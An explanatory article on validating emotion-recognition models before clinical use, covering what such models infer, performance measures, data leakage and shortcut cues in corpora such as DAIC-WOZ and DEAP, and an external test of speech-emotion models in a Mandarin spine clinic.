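# External validation of emotion-recognition models before clinical use

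## What emotion-recognition models infer and how they are tested

Emotion-recognition models estimate a person's emotional state from signals such as voice, face, heart rate or phone use. Developers collect recordings, label each one, and use machine learning to fit a model that predicts the label from the recording. Proposed medical uses include therapy apps that respond to a patient's expression, monitors for people who cannot report their pain, and voice tests that screen for depression. Measuring pain and screening for depression are different tasks from identifying an emotion, but they use the same signals and much the same software.

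Developers first build and test most emotion-recognition models on a single corpus, a dataset of labelled recordings that one team collected under one protocol. Whether a good score on that corpus carries over to a clinic's patients depends on what the model predicts and how its developers tested it.

### From recording to alert

*Facial Emotion Recognition of 16 Distinct Emotions From Smartphone Videos* (Keinert, 2025) illustrates the usual sequence of steps. Sixty-three participants held a phone in one hand and filmed themselves conveying emotions ranging from disgust to tranquility, which gave 14,412 clips. Software trimmed each clip to the part where the participant was speaking. The next step was to compute features, the numbers that summarise a recording. One set described facial action units, the individual muscle movements (such as raising the inner brow) listed in the Facial Action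 Coding System. Another set came from a neural network that had learned its own representation of images without a human list of movements. A classifier then turned the features into a score for each emotion.

The best classifier used action units alone. On held-out clips, it separated positive from negative emotions with a macro recall (the share of each class that the model finds, averaged over the classes) of 92.9%. Three trained human observers reached 91.0%. When distinguishing all 16 emotions, the model got between 59.0% and 90.0% right, depending on the emotion, and the observers got between 87.4% and 99.8%.

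In a clinical product, someone also chooses a threshold, the score above which a result counts as positive, and the software turns each positive into an alert or a note in the record. The clinician then cannot tell a score just over the threshold from one far above it, or see what went wrong in earlier steps. Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions*, filmed 158 healthy Korean adults and ran the videos through iMotions, a commercial face-analysis program. In some participants, eyebrow shape and makeup inflated the reading for a raised inner brow, and the program scored them as sad. It scored naturally large eyes as fear. The researchers checked the extreme readings by hand and excluded seven people, which a clinic could not do with its patients.

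How the data are labelled matters as much as how the model works. In Keinert's corpus, the label was the emotion that the training had told the participant to convey. Participants, nine in ten of them university students, followed instructions for the face and body and spoke a fixed sentence for each emotion. Because the sentences were fixed, Keinert kept the sound out of the model, but the video still shows the lips forming them. The 92.9% therefore measures how well a model identifies the emotion a young adult was told to perform. That may be just what a training app needs, but it doesn't show how well the model can tell what a patient feels.

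### Four targets

An emotion-recognition model may infer the expression a patient shows, the emotion she feels, her symptom score or her diagnosis, and the correct outputs can differ for the same patient. For example, a woman at a follow-up appointment might smile at her doctor and say that work has been busy, but feel wretched. A model of her expression should output a smile, or "happy" if its labels came from people watching the video. A model of her emotion should output distress, a label only she can supply. A model of her symptom score should output 13 if that is what she would score on a form such as the PHQ-9, a nine-item self-report depression questionnaire on which 10 or more is the usual cut-off (the PHQ-8 omits the item on suicidal thoughts). A model of her diagnosis should predict what a clinician would conclude after a structured interview such as the SCID-5. If she has felt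 like this for only ten days, the clinician will not diagnose major depression, which requires two weeks.

Her case is realistic. *Smiling in Pain* (Kunz, Prkachin and Lautenbacher, 2013) found that volunteers smiled more often during painful stimuli than during non-painful ones. *#MyDepressionLooksLike*, an analysis of tweets about depression, collected 236 that described hiding behind a mask, often a faked smile. The tweets leave little doubt that the habit exists, but they cannot show how common it is among patients.

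Even the expressed emotion can be ambiguous, because a listener may hear a different emotion from the one the speaker intended. *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition* (2026) compares the two in Emozionalmente, a corpus of 6,902 acted speech clips with five listener votes each. The most common vote matched the intended emotion in 79% of clips, while a single listener's vote matched it 66% of the time. All five listeners agreed on only about a quarter of the clips. Facial expressions also vary. *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions* reports that, in photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios, only fear, happiness and surprise had facial expressions that were even moderately consistent and distinctive.

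A model that agrees with observers about a speaker's emotion may not agree with the speaker. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) trained speech models on podcast clips rated by outside listeners, then tested them on MuSE, a set of English monologues rated by both observers and the speakers themselves. Agreement was measured with the concordance correlation coefficient, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For activation, meaning how calm or excited a person is, the audio model scored 0.48 against observers' ratings and 0.03 against speakers' ratings. For valence, meaning how negative or positive the feeling is, it scored 0.42 and 0.26. The model and recordings were the same in both tests, and only the reference standard, the measurement a model is scored against, changed. Modeling the observers better would hardly have helped with activation,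 because their own ratings did not agree with the speakers' (−0.04).

On IEMOCAP, a corpus of acted conversations, agreement on activation fell only from 0.61 to 0.53, but the speakers had rated themselves after watching their own recordings, so they were probably judging themselves partly as observers. Valence was also much more predictable when people talked about something that mattered to them. Agreement with the speaker reached 0.8 in the monologues that a language model had graded as most personally significant and was near zero in the least significant ones. Outside judgments of emotion therefore do track the speaker's own in some situations, and a test has to establish whether the clinic is one of them.

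Symptom scores can also disagree with diagnoses. Meng, Li and Sun (2026), in *Clustering Analysis of Emotional Expression, Personality Traits, and Psychological Symptoms*, admitted only people with no current psychiatric diagnosis, yet their screening classed 26.5% of the 151 participants as high-risk. Some of those people may have had an undiagnosed illness, and others may have been temporarily distressed. A questionnaire cannot distinguish between the two. Meng and colleagues use their 90-item symptom checklist only for screening, and they treat facial expression as behaviour, making no claim about felt emotion.

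### The dispute over reading emotion from faces

Psychologists have long disagreed about how well emotions can be inferred from faces. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence for anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Someone who sees a smile and concludes that the person is happy makes what Barrett and colleagues call a reverse inference. This inference requires the probability that a smiling person is happy, but researchers typically make people happy and count how often they smile, which measures the probability that a happy person smiles. The two probabilities can differ because people also smile for other reasons.

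Barrett and colleagues set four criteria for inferring an emotion from a facial expression. People must make the expression often enough when they feel the emotion (reliability) and seldom otherwise (specificity). The link must also hold across situations and cultures (generalizability) and justify a conclusion about the person's inner state (validity). For reliability, they cited a meta-analysis of 47 studies and 3,599 people, in which the expected expression appeared in about 19% of emotional episodes and its intensity correlated with the emotion at 0.32. No overall figure was available for specificity, because most studies do not report how often the expression appears without the emotion. They concluded that people scowl in anger and smile in happiness more often than chance would produce, but too inconsistently for anyone to diagnose an emotion from the face alone.

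*Mapping the Passions* (2019), a reply in the same journal issue, argues that such evidence shows little about facial expression in general, because it discredits a model that was always poor, with six emotions and one standard face for each. People reliably distinguish dozens of emotional states, and they express them in blends of face, body and voice that a six-way test does not detect.

The other defence concerns the size of the effect. In *Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions?*, Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) put the average co-occurrence of an emotion and its full expected expression at 0.13, or 0.23 when partial expressions counted. The correlation between the intensity of the emotion and of the expression was 0.30. They concluded that the six emotions do not reliably co-occur with their predicted signals. *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals*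 (2023) draws the opposite conclusion from the same meta-analysis, arguing that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology. Both conclusions are defensible because they concern different questions. A correlation of 0.30 is respectable for a finding about people in general, but it leaves 91% of the variance unexplained, which is a great deal when the subject is one patient.

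The defenders' own data support the same conclusion. Cowen, Brooks and colleagues (2024), in *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures*, gathered 45,231 webcam reactions to 2,185 short videos. Several of them work at Hume AI, a developer of emotion-recognition software. When they averaged the facial expressions of everyone who had watched a video, they could predict the average reported feeling with a correlation of 0.70 in the United States and 0.80 in Japan. Predictions from individual reactions were only modestly accurate, even though the researchers had asked the volunteers to use their faces expressively. Averaging over viewers is useful for studying a film, but a clinician assessing one patient can't average across people.

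In individuals, the agreement between facial scores and self-reported feeling varies by emotion. Among the 148 people whom Choi and colleagues kept in their analysis, the correlation was 0.43 for joy and 0.28 for anxiety, but it was not significant for sadness, the emotion most relevant to a depression clinic. Agreement may also differ in patients. Ivančík, Čavojská and colleagues recorded 38 people with schizophrenia in a short conversation (*Facial expressions and emotional experience during social interaction in autism and schizophrenia*, 2026). Software rated their faces as more neutral than those of healthy volunteers, yet the feelings they reported were not significantly different. Within the schizophrenia group, facial scores had no relation to reported emotion. The sample was small and this last analysis was exploratory, so the finding is a reason for caution rather than a reliable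 estimate.

### Measures of performance

Suppose that a model screens 200 patients, of whom 40 have depression according to a diagnostic interview. The numbers are invented.

| | Depression | No depression | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model flags the patient | 30 | 32 | 62 |
| Model does not flag | 10 | 128 | 138 |
| Total | 40 | 160 | 200 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases that the model flags, here 30/40, or 75%. Specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag, here 128/160, or 80%. Macro recall is the mean of the two, 77.5%. Accuracy is the share of all patients whom the model classifies correctly, here 158/200, or 79%. Accuracy can be misleading, because a program that never flagged anyone would be 80% accurate on these patients but find no cases. Its macro recall would be 50%, which is chance for two classes. With 16 emotions, chance macro recall is about 6%.

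Each of these figures applies to a single threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more cases but also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The table allows 40 × 160 = 6,400 such pairs, and if the case scored higher in 5,440 of them, the AUC would be 0.85. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it can stay high even when the threshold no longer works. If a new microphone raised every patient's score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but the old threshold could flag far too many healthy people.

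Calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. The AUC doesn't measure this because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. If a model is well calibrated, about 30 in 100 of the patients to whom it gives a 30% probability of depression turn out to have it. Halving all of that model's probabilities would make them too low without changing the AUC.

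A clinician looking at an alert wants to know something else again, namely how likely this patient is to have the condition. That is the positive predictive value (PPV), and it is Barrett and colleagues' reverse inference in clinical form:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In the table, prevalence is 20% and the PPV is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.16), or 48%, which matches the 30 true cases among 62 flags. If the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, were used in a general practice where 5% of patients have depression, the PPV would drop to 0.0375 / (0.0375 + 0.19), about 16%, so about five flags in six would be false. In a corpus where half the speakers have depression, its PPV would be 79%.

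### Grades of validation

Each of these measures can come from an easy test or a hard one. The easiest is an in-domain test, which uses held-out data from the corpus that trained the model. Developers often use cross-validation, in which they divide the data into, say, five parts, train on four, test on the fifth, repeat until each part has served as the test set, and average the results. How they divide the data is crucial. Keinert's participants recorded about 240 clips each, and randomly splitting the clips in a corpus like that would put nearly every face in both the training and test sets. A model could then score well partly by recognising people. This is a form of leakage, in which information about the test data reaches the model during training. Splitting by person prevents it by keeping all of each person's recordings in the same set.

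Schuller, Vlasenko and colleagues (2015), in *Cross-Corpus Acoustic Emotion Recognition*, complained that splits by speaker were still less common than simple cross-validation, and that acted speech and hand-picked clips inflated the results further. In about 1,800 evaluations across six speech databases, models trained on one database and tested on another performed markedly worse than models trained and tested on the same database.

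Clinical statisticians met the same problem in models that predict disease from data such as age and blood pressure, and they rank the tests by strength. A random split of one cohort is the weakest. *Prognosis Research Strategy (PROGRESS) 3* found that 14 of 61 studies developing a model had relied on a random split, and criticizes the method because the two halves differ in time and place only by chance. Testing on later patients at the same site (temporal validation) is stronger, since staff, equipment and referrals change over time, but *Methodological guidance for the evaluation and updating of clinical prediction models* still ranks it as weak.

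Strict external validation tests an unchanged model on people and data that played no part in building it, from another site, population or protocol. Testing in a new hospital or country is more demanding than testing on data from a new year because, as *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* points out, staff in different places also measure and interpret things differently. Developers with data from several hospitals can approximate a test at a new site with leave-one-site-out validation, which *Perspectives on validation of clinical predictive algorithms* describes. They train on all sites but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each site. The most demanding test applies the model to a different kind of patient, such as children instead of adults, or patients in general practice instead of a specialist clinic.

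*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* argues that a favourable external result never proves that a model applies universally, and that researchers should instead learn how its performance varies over many places and times. For a clinic, "externally validated" is therefore an incomplete description unless it comes with where the model was tested, on whom, and what its output was compared with.

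### What has to stay the same

A buyer or clinician can infer from a model's good score on held-out data that it will work on their patients if those patients are statistically similar to the ones in the developers' data, as though they were the next batch the developers had recruited. For that to be true, five things must stay the same.

- The people. Age, language, culture, illness and medication all affect how a person speaks and moves. The flat faces in Ivančík and colleagues' schizophrenia group would mislead a model that had learned from healthy volunteers.
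- The recording. Microphone, camera angle, lighting, room noise and file compression change the features before any emotion enters into it.
- The task. Reading a set sentence, posing an emotion, watching a film and answering a doctor's questions produce different behaviour from the same person.
- The mix of classes. If depression is rarer in the clinic than in the corpus, the PPV falls even when sensitivity and specificity hold, and the model's probabilities will tend to run too high.
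- The reference standard. A model that matches observers may fail against self-report, as in El-Tawil and colleagues' test, and agreement with a questionnaire does not guarantee agreement with a diagnostic interview.

In practice these conditions seldom change one at a time. A second hospital has different patients and microphones, and often a different questionnaire, so if a model scores lower there, researchers can tell that the inference failed but not which change caused the failure.

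## How a model can score well on its own corpus without detecting emotion

A good in-domain score can mislead even when nothing changes between the corpus and the clinic, because the model may not be detecting emotion. It may rely on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in that corpus without reflecting the person's state. Or leakage may have raised its score, because it recognised a person or even a particular minute of recording from the training data.

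### The interviewer's questions in DAIC-WOZ

The Distress Analysis Interview Corpus – Wizard of Oz (DAIC-WOZ) is one of the most widely used datasets for automatic depression detection. It contains interviews with 189 people, both US military veterans and members of the public from the Los Angeles area. The interviewer, Ellie, is an animated character controlled by a human operator in another room (hence "Wizard of Oz"). The operator chooses from 191 fixed prompts, including questions about sleep, murmurs of encouragement and expressions of sympathy. Each participant's label comes from the PHQ-8 questionnaire, so a model trained on the corpus predicts a questionnaire result. The standard split has 107 interviews for training, 35 for development and 47 for testing, and no participant appears in more than one part.

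Several teams had reported high scores from models that used Ellie's prompts along with the answers. They said the prompts helped by giving the model context for interpreting the replies. Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, suspected that the prompts were revealing the label. They trained two kinds of text model, each once on the participants' words alone and once on Ellie's prompts alone. One was a Longformer, a neural network that processes long texts in order. The other was a graph convolutional network (GCN), which ignores word order and uses which words occur in which interviews.

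The models were scored by macro F1 on the 35 development interviews, 12 of them with depressed participants. The F1 for a class is the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, and the macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the depressed and non-depressed classes. A program that labeled every participant non-depressed would score 0.40 on these interviews.

| Text the model read | Longformer | GCN |
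|---|---|---|
| Participant's words only | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Ellie's prompts only | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Both (depressed only if both versions agree) | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The 0.90 was the highest score reported on this corpus from text alone. But models that read none of the participant's words scored nearly as high, and higher than models that read only the participant's words. Context for the participant's replies cannot explain this, since the models had no replies to interpret.

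The GCN gives every word its own probability of belonging to the depressed group, and Burdisso and colleagues used these probabilities to find out which parts of the interview mattered. They marked the words with a probability above 0.5 and plotted where these fell in each interview. In the participants' speech, the marked words were scattered throughout. In Ellie's prompts, they clustered in a narrow band after the halfway point, where the questions turn to past mental health problems. In one interview, the participant had been diagnosed with depression as a child, and Ellie asked when that was and whether the participant still went to therapy. The model classified this person from four questions in that part of the interview. It did not use the question about having a diagnosis, which Ellie may ask people in either group, but the follow-up questions revealed the participant's answer.

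As a check, they cut the interviews in half and retrained the Longformer on each half. Using only Ellie's prompts, it scored 0.60 with the first half and 0.84 with the second, the same as with the whole interview. Using only the participants' words, its scores differed much less between the halves (0.67 and 0.73).

The follow-up questions do help predict depression, since people with a past diagnosis are more likely to be depressed now, but a doctor can find out about a past diagnosis by asking. The cue would also be missing for patients with undiagnosed depression, who are the most important to find through screening. Burdisso and colleagues tested only transcripts, but Ellie's voice is on the audio too, so a speech model may be able to use the same cue unless its developers cut the interviewer out.

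Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, repeated the comparison and added the 47 test interviews. Scores fell sharply, with the GCN dropping from 0.88 to 0.62 on Ellie's prompts and from 0.85 to 0.59 on the participants' words. The Longformer now did worse with the prompts than with the participants' words (0.53 against 0.68). The researchers had chosen each model's settings by its score on the development set, which has so few depressed people that choosing the best of many settings can inflate the score considerably. The advantage of the prompts on DAIC-WOZ is therefore less certain than the 2024 figures suggest, but these results don't undermine the evidence about where the models using Ellie's prompts found their cues.

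The shortcut can arise with more than one interview script. Watawana and colleagues found signs of it in E-DAIC, the extended version of the corpus, and a much stronger case in ANDROIDS, a set of interviews with 116 Italian speakers whom clinicians had classed as depressed or not. The Longformer scored 0.98 on ANDROIDS from the interviewers' questions and 0.79 from the participants' answers, even though the interviewers had instructions to say as little as possible.

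### One person on both sides of the split

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Neural networks need many examples, so researchers usually cut each recording into segments of a few seconds and treat each segment as a separate example. Many then split the segments into training and test sets at random instead of by person.

Brookshire, Kasper and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage in deep learning studies of translational EEG*, measured how the split between training and test data affects accuracy. They had recordings from 49 patients with dementia due to Alzheimer's disease and 49 people who complained of memory problems but showed no sign of even mild impairment. They reused a published network unaltered and changed only the split. When they divided two-second segments at random, the network was 99.8% accurate. When they kept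 all of each person's segments on the same side of the split, accuracy fell to 53.0% (confidence interval 43.1% to 64.8%), a range that includes the 50% expected from guessing.

In an invented example, ten people each record ten voice clips and label every clip "distressed" or "calm". Five of them are having a bad month and each label eight of their clips distressed. The other five each label two distressed, so the corpus has 50 distressed clips and 50 calm ones. The model cannot detect distress, but it can tell the voices apart, and it gives each new clip whichever label that speaker used more often in the training data.

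Suppose the developers test the model by holding out two clips from each person at a time, until every clip has been held out once. The eight clips left in training always show the speaker's usual label. The model therefore labels all 50 clips from the first group distressed and all 50 from the second group calm, and gets 40 right in each group. Its accuracy, sensitivity, specificity and macro recall are all 80%, so it looks like a decent distress detector. If the developers instead hold out all of a person's clips together, the model has no training data on that person's voice and is right about half the time.

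This model gives every clip from the same speaker the same label, so it could never distinguish a patient's bad day from a good one. If the label were a diagnosis, all ten of a person's clips would share it, and the clip-wise score would be 100%. Brookshire and colleagues found a similar result with Alzheimer's disease. In a second experiment, they used recordings from 14 people with epilepsy and tested whether the network could identify the segments that contained a seizure. Each patient had segments with and without seizures, so recognising the patient was not enough to determine the label. The score fell from 79.1% with segments held out at random to 65.1% with whole patients held out, a smaller drop than in the Alzheimer's experiment.

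This kind of leakage is common. Brookshire and colleagues reviewed 63 studies that used deep learning on EEG to identify a psychiatric or neurological condition, and found only 17 that clearly avoided leakage. Three of the nine depression studies they reviewed tested the model only on people whose data was not used in training.

### The DEAP dataset and a watermelon

Emotion research has the same problem. DEAP, a widely used EEG emotion dataset, contains recordings from 32 healthy adults who each watched 40 one-minute music videos and rated their own valence and arousal (activation) after every video. In *Subject Identity Confounds qEEG Emotion Recognition on DEAP and DREAMER*, Pandilova, Stojmenski and colleagues (2026) cut the recordings into four-second segments that overlapped by half and trained a model to separate high ratings from low ones. They then made the train-test split stricter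 one step at a time, keeping the features and type of model the same. The figures are AUCs.

| What the test set shares with the training set | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| The same people and the same viewings | 0.689 | 0.711 |
| The same people, but different viewings | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| Neither | 0.500 | 0.484 |

Pandilova and colleagues also built a working version of the voice-recognising model in the example above. It ignored the EEG and scored each viewing by how often that participant had given high ratings in the training data. With segments divided at random, it reached an AUC of 0.60 for valence and 0.68 for arousal, which is 53% and 84% of the EEG model's advantage over chance. The EEG features identified which of the 32 people a recording came from with 99.8% accuracy. Each person sat for a single session, so this identification may have relied on the fit of the electrodes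 as much as on brain activity.

The features did contain some emotional signal, but it differed from person to person. When the researchers trained a model on a participant's own viewings instead of everyone else's, the average AUC for valence rose from 0.56 to 0.65. There was no reliable gain for arousal, or for either rating on DREAMER, a smaller dataset recorded with a cheap wearable headset.

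*Sneaky emotions* (Moreno-Alcayde, Traver and Leiva, 2023) kept the DEAP test segments fixed and moved more and more of the test participants' other segments into the training set. With none of these segments in training, accuracy was at chance. It rose steadily as their number grew, reaching about 90% in the most favourable setup. Adding other people's data to the training set made no difference.

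Leakage can occur even when a model is trained and tested on one person's data. Khan, Sweet and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Review Process Failures in Affective State Estimation*, trained a separate valence model for each DEAP participant. When they cut each one-minute recording into 60 segments and split these randomly between training and test sets, accuracy approached 100%. When they kept each recording within a single set, accuracy stayed near 52%. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) explains that segments from the same minute resemble one another because they share slow drifts in the signal and in the electrodes' contact with the skin. A model can therefore label a test segment by matching it to training segments from the same recording.

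To show that this requires neither emotion nor brain activity, Khan and colleagues put an EEG cap on a watermelon. They cut the recording into 40 one-minute "trials" and gave each a random label. Accuracy again rose with the number of segments when they split the segments randomly between training and test sets. They also reviewed 101 well-cited papers on DEAP and judged that 58 made this mistake and about 87% made it or a related one. The exact shares are uncertain because they relied on the papers' own descriptions, which were often vague.

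### Acted speech

Speech models also lose accuracy when tested on speakers they weren't trained on. Baah-Mensah and Owusu (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, re-ran seven speech-emotion models from five published papers on three corpora of acted speech, once with the same speakers in training and testing and once with separate speakers. All 21 combinations of model and corpus were less accurate with separate speakers, by between 6.9 and 63.1 percentage points. The largest loss was on SAVEE, a corpus with only four speakers, where one network fell from 88.1% to 25.0%, compared with about 14% for guessing.

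Baah-Mensah and Owusu attribute the losses to memorised speakers, but the mechanism must differ from the one in the worked example. Every actor in these corpora performs every emotion, so recognising the actor reveals little or nothing about the label. The model benefits instead from training clips of that actor performing the same emotion. A shortage of voices also contributes to the gap, since holding out a SAVEE speaker leaves at most three to learn from, and a model trained on so little variety would struggle with a new voice anyway. Some of the original papers widened the gap further by adding altered copies of the clips before splitting them, which puts near-duplicates in the test set. The shortage of voices can't be the whole explanation, though, because a model trained on EARS, which has 107 speakers, still fell from 80.4% to 49.6%.

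Some models lose much less. One built on wav2vec2, a network pre-trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, fell from 96.8% to 89.9% on the corpus EMO-DB. EEG models also differ in how much they lose. In *Subject-independent classification of ADHD from pediatric EEG*, which covered 121 children, older methods lost more than 24 points when the researchers split the data by child, while a compact neural network still reached 72.7%. A clean split doesn't always reduce a model to chance, and one model's loss can't be used to predict another's.

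A score can be valid even when the same people appear in the training and test data. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) works through a scenario with 30 people and 20 EEG segments each, in which a classifier is 97.0% accurate when the segments are divided at random and 71.0% accurate when whole people are held out. The guide notes that the two figures measure different things. The higher one estimates performance on new segments from people whose data the model was trained on. That may be the right measure for a device that is trained on each user before it starts work, although Khan and colleagues' watermelon shows that segments from one recording must still not be divided between the training and test data. A screening test is used on people who were not in the training data, so only the lower figure applies. Of the experiments covered by *Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*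 (2025), 35.7% used some form of split within each person and 45.2% held people out, so two published accuracies may not measure the same thing.

### What a clean protocol fixes

To support a claim about new patients, developers have to split the data by person and make every other choice without looking at the test data, including which features to keep and how to tune the model. Khan and colleagues, again using the watermelon, raised the classifier's accuracy on random labels from 50.5% to 77.6% by tuning it on data that included the test set.

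A model's score can even depend on when training stops. A neural network changes with each pass through the training data, and researchers often save many versions and report the best. Suo, Wang and Li (2026), in *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, tested this on SEED, a dataset in which 15 people watched 15 film clips in each of three sessions. Choosing among 80 saved versions of a network instead of five raised the score by 6.24 points on the trials used for choosing, but did not improve it on other trials from the same session. When they trained and tested on different sessions, the score rose by 8.06 points on the trials used for choosing and by 4.47 points on the other trials. Searching more versions can therefore produce a better model, but developers need separate data to measure the improvement.

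These precautions remove leakage between people, but SEED has another weakness. Its designers assigned an emotion to each film clip and gave that label to everyone who watched it, whereas DEAP's participants rated their own feelings. A model can therefore predict SEED's labels by recognising the clip from the viewer's brain activity, without detecting emotion. Testing on held-out people doesn't prevent this, because they watched the same clips.

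In *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, Xu and Plataniotis (2026) tested three published methods on SEED and on FACED, a dataset of 123 people built the same way, holding out people and videos together. Every method lost accuracy when the classifier was tested on videos it had not been trained on. The losses ranged from 2 to 44 points and were about 12 points for the two methods the researchers could reproduce on SEED. These are minimum estimates, because the part of each model that computes the features had already been exposed to data from every video. Developers can avoid inflated scores by holding out the videos as well, but they will only think to do so if they realise that the label belongs to the video.

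The shortcut in DAIC-WOZ is even harder to detect. The standard split already puts different people in the training and held-out sets, but both sets contain the same follow-up questions, so a model that relies on those questions still scores well. Burdisso and colleagues found the problem only because they suspected a particular cue and trained a model on that cue alone. Removing Ellie's prompts eliminates it, but the corpus may contain other cues that nobody has thought to test.

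Even without leakage, a score describes performance on only one corpus. Baah-Mensah and Owusu trained and tested the wav2vec2 model separately on three corpora, holding out the test speakers each time. It was 89.9% accurate on EMO-DB, 70.8% on RAVDESS and 58.8% on SAVEE. The corpora differ in their actors and in the number of actors available for training, and RAVDESS has eight emotions while the others have seven. A buyer who knew only the EMO-DB figure could not have predicted the other two, even though the developers had retrained the model for each corpus and all the speakers were acting.

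## Speech-emotion models tested on consultations in a spine clinic

EMO-DB, RAVDESS and SAVEE contain recordings of actors performing set sentences. Patients at a hospital appointment speak in their own words, mostly about symptoms and treatment, with other people talking nearby. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations*, Yeung, He and colleagues (2026) tested three freely available speech-emotion models, without retraining them, on recordings of such appointments. This was therefore an external validation in the strict sense.

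### The clips and the models

The recordings come from the spine outpatient clinics of the University of Hong Kong–Shenzhen Hospital, where doctors wore a small microphone on the lapel. The researchers took one clip of 5 to 50 seconds from each of 65 speakers (31 patients and 34 relatives). Trained raters labelled 38 clips neutral, 9 sad, 6 happy, 5 fearful, 4 surprised and 3 angry.

The three models tested, emotion2vec+, SenseVoice and FunASR, provide fewer than three independent tests. FunASR is a toolkit that passes audio through a chain of other models. It gave the same answer as SenseVoice on all 65 clips, so it may have been running SenseVoice. *FunAudioLLM* (2024) reports that emotion2vec+ was used to generate the emotion labels in SenseVoice's training data. All three models were right on 35 clips and all three were wrong on 24, but because the models are related, their agreement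 adds little evidence.

The developers had tested the smaller version of SenseVoice on public corpora, and a hospital that looked up the model would find the scores from those tests.

| Speech | Accuracy | Macro recall |
|---|---|---|
| ESD (acted, English and Mandarin) | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| CREMA-D (acted, English) | 74.0% | 73.1% |
| CASIA (acted, Mandarin) | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| IEMOCAP (acted conversations, English) | 65.7% | 70.5% |
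| MSP-Podcast (podcasts, English) | 64.1% | 49.4% |
| MELD (television dialogue, English) | 57.8% | 50.8% |
| Spine clinic (consultations, Mandarin) | 61.5% | 24.6% |

The model's accuracy in the clinic is about average for the corpora, but its macro recall there is half that on the hardest public corpus. The public scores may also be somewhat inflated. According to the emotion2vec model card, the first version of emotion2vec+ was trained on the academic corpora in EmoBox, a benchmark collection that includes all six public corpora in the table, so SenseVoice may have learned from them indirectly.

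### One set of predictions, four scores

SenseVoice labelled 40 of the 65 clips correctly, two more than a program that always answered "neutral" would have. It correctly labelled 37 of the 38 neutral clips and three of the six happy ones, but none of the 21 sad, fearful, surprised or angry clips. emotion2vec+ labelled 36 clips correctly (32 neutral, three happy and one sad), so it was less accurate than always answering "neutral".

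Yeung and colleagues scored the predictions in several ways. The last column, calculated from their label counts, gives the score for always answering "neutral".

| Measure | SenseVoice | emotion2vec+ | Always "neutral" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.5% | 55.4% | 58.5% |
| Mean per-class accuracy | 87.2% | 85.1% | 86.2% |
| Per-class accuracy, weighted towards rare classes | 92.5% | 90.6% | 91.9% |
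| Macro recall | 24.6% | 24.2% | 16.7% |

Mean per-class accuracy treats each clip as six yes-or-no questions (is it angry? is it sad?) and averages the accuracy across the six. True negatives count as correct, so a model that never labels a clip angry is right about the 62 clips that are not angry and scores 95.4% on anger while missing all three angry clips. A misclassified clip makes only two of its six answers wrong, those for the true emotion and the predicted one. A model that misclassified every clip would therefore still score 66.7%. SenseVoice misclassified 25 clips, so 50 of its 390 answers were wrong and it scored 87.2%.

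Giving more weight to rare classes, a common remedy for imbalance, makes the problem worse here. Anger gets almost 13 times the weight of neutral, and it is so rare that nearly all of its score comes from true negatives.

Macro recall is the average of the recall for each class, and it ignores true negatives. SenseVoice correctly identified 97.4% of the neutral clips, 50% of the happy ones and none in the other four classes, so its macro recall was 24.6%. Yeung and colleagues call this figure "weighted sample accuracy". They weight each clip by the inverse of its class's frequency, which gives every class the same total weight and makes the result equal to macro recall.

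The spine-clinic paper's terms could easily mislead readers who compare it with other work. Speech researchers usually write "unweighted accuracy" for macro recall and "weighted accuracy" for plain accuracy, but most of this paper uses "unweighted accuracy" for plain accuracy. Someone who compared its 61.5% with SenseVoice's published unweighted accuracy of 70.5% on IEMOCAP would conclude that the model had lost 9 points in the clinic, when its macro recall was 46 points lower. Part of that loss reflects a harder task, since researchers usually test IEMOCAP with four emotions, where guessing gives 25%.

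The classes contain so few clips that the figures for single emotions mean little. A model that detected half of all angry speech would still miss all three angry clips one time in eight. Chance is a less likely explanation for missing all 21 sad, fearful, surprised and angry clips, because a model that detected even a fifth of such speech would miss them all less than 1% of the time.

### How far to trust the labels

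A model can also score badly because the labels are wrong. Ten researchers rated the clips, with up to six usable votes on each, and the majority decided the label. To measure their agreement, Yeung and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of rater pairs who chose the same emotion. Chance agreement is the share we would expect if the raters had chosen at random but used each emotion as often as they did overall. Kappa is 1 when all raters agree and 0 when observed agreement equals chance agreement.

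The median kappa was 0.23, which corresponds roughly to a four-to-two split among the raters on a typical clip. The published kappas fit panels of six raters and a chance agreement of about 31%. If four raters choose "sad" and two choose "neutral", 7 of the 15 possible pairs agree, or 47%, and (0.47 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31) is 0.23. Agreement was much better for happy clips (mean kappa 0.76) and close to chance for fearful (0.08) and surprised ones (0.01). On 14 clips the raters agreed less than chance would predict, and a clinician decided the label.

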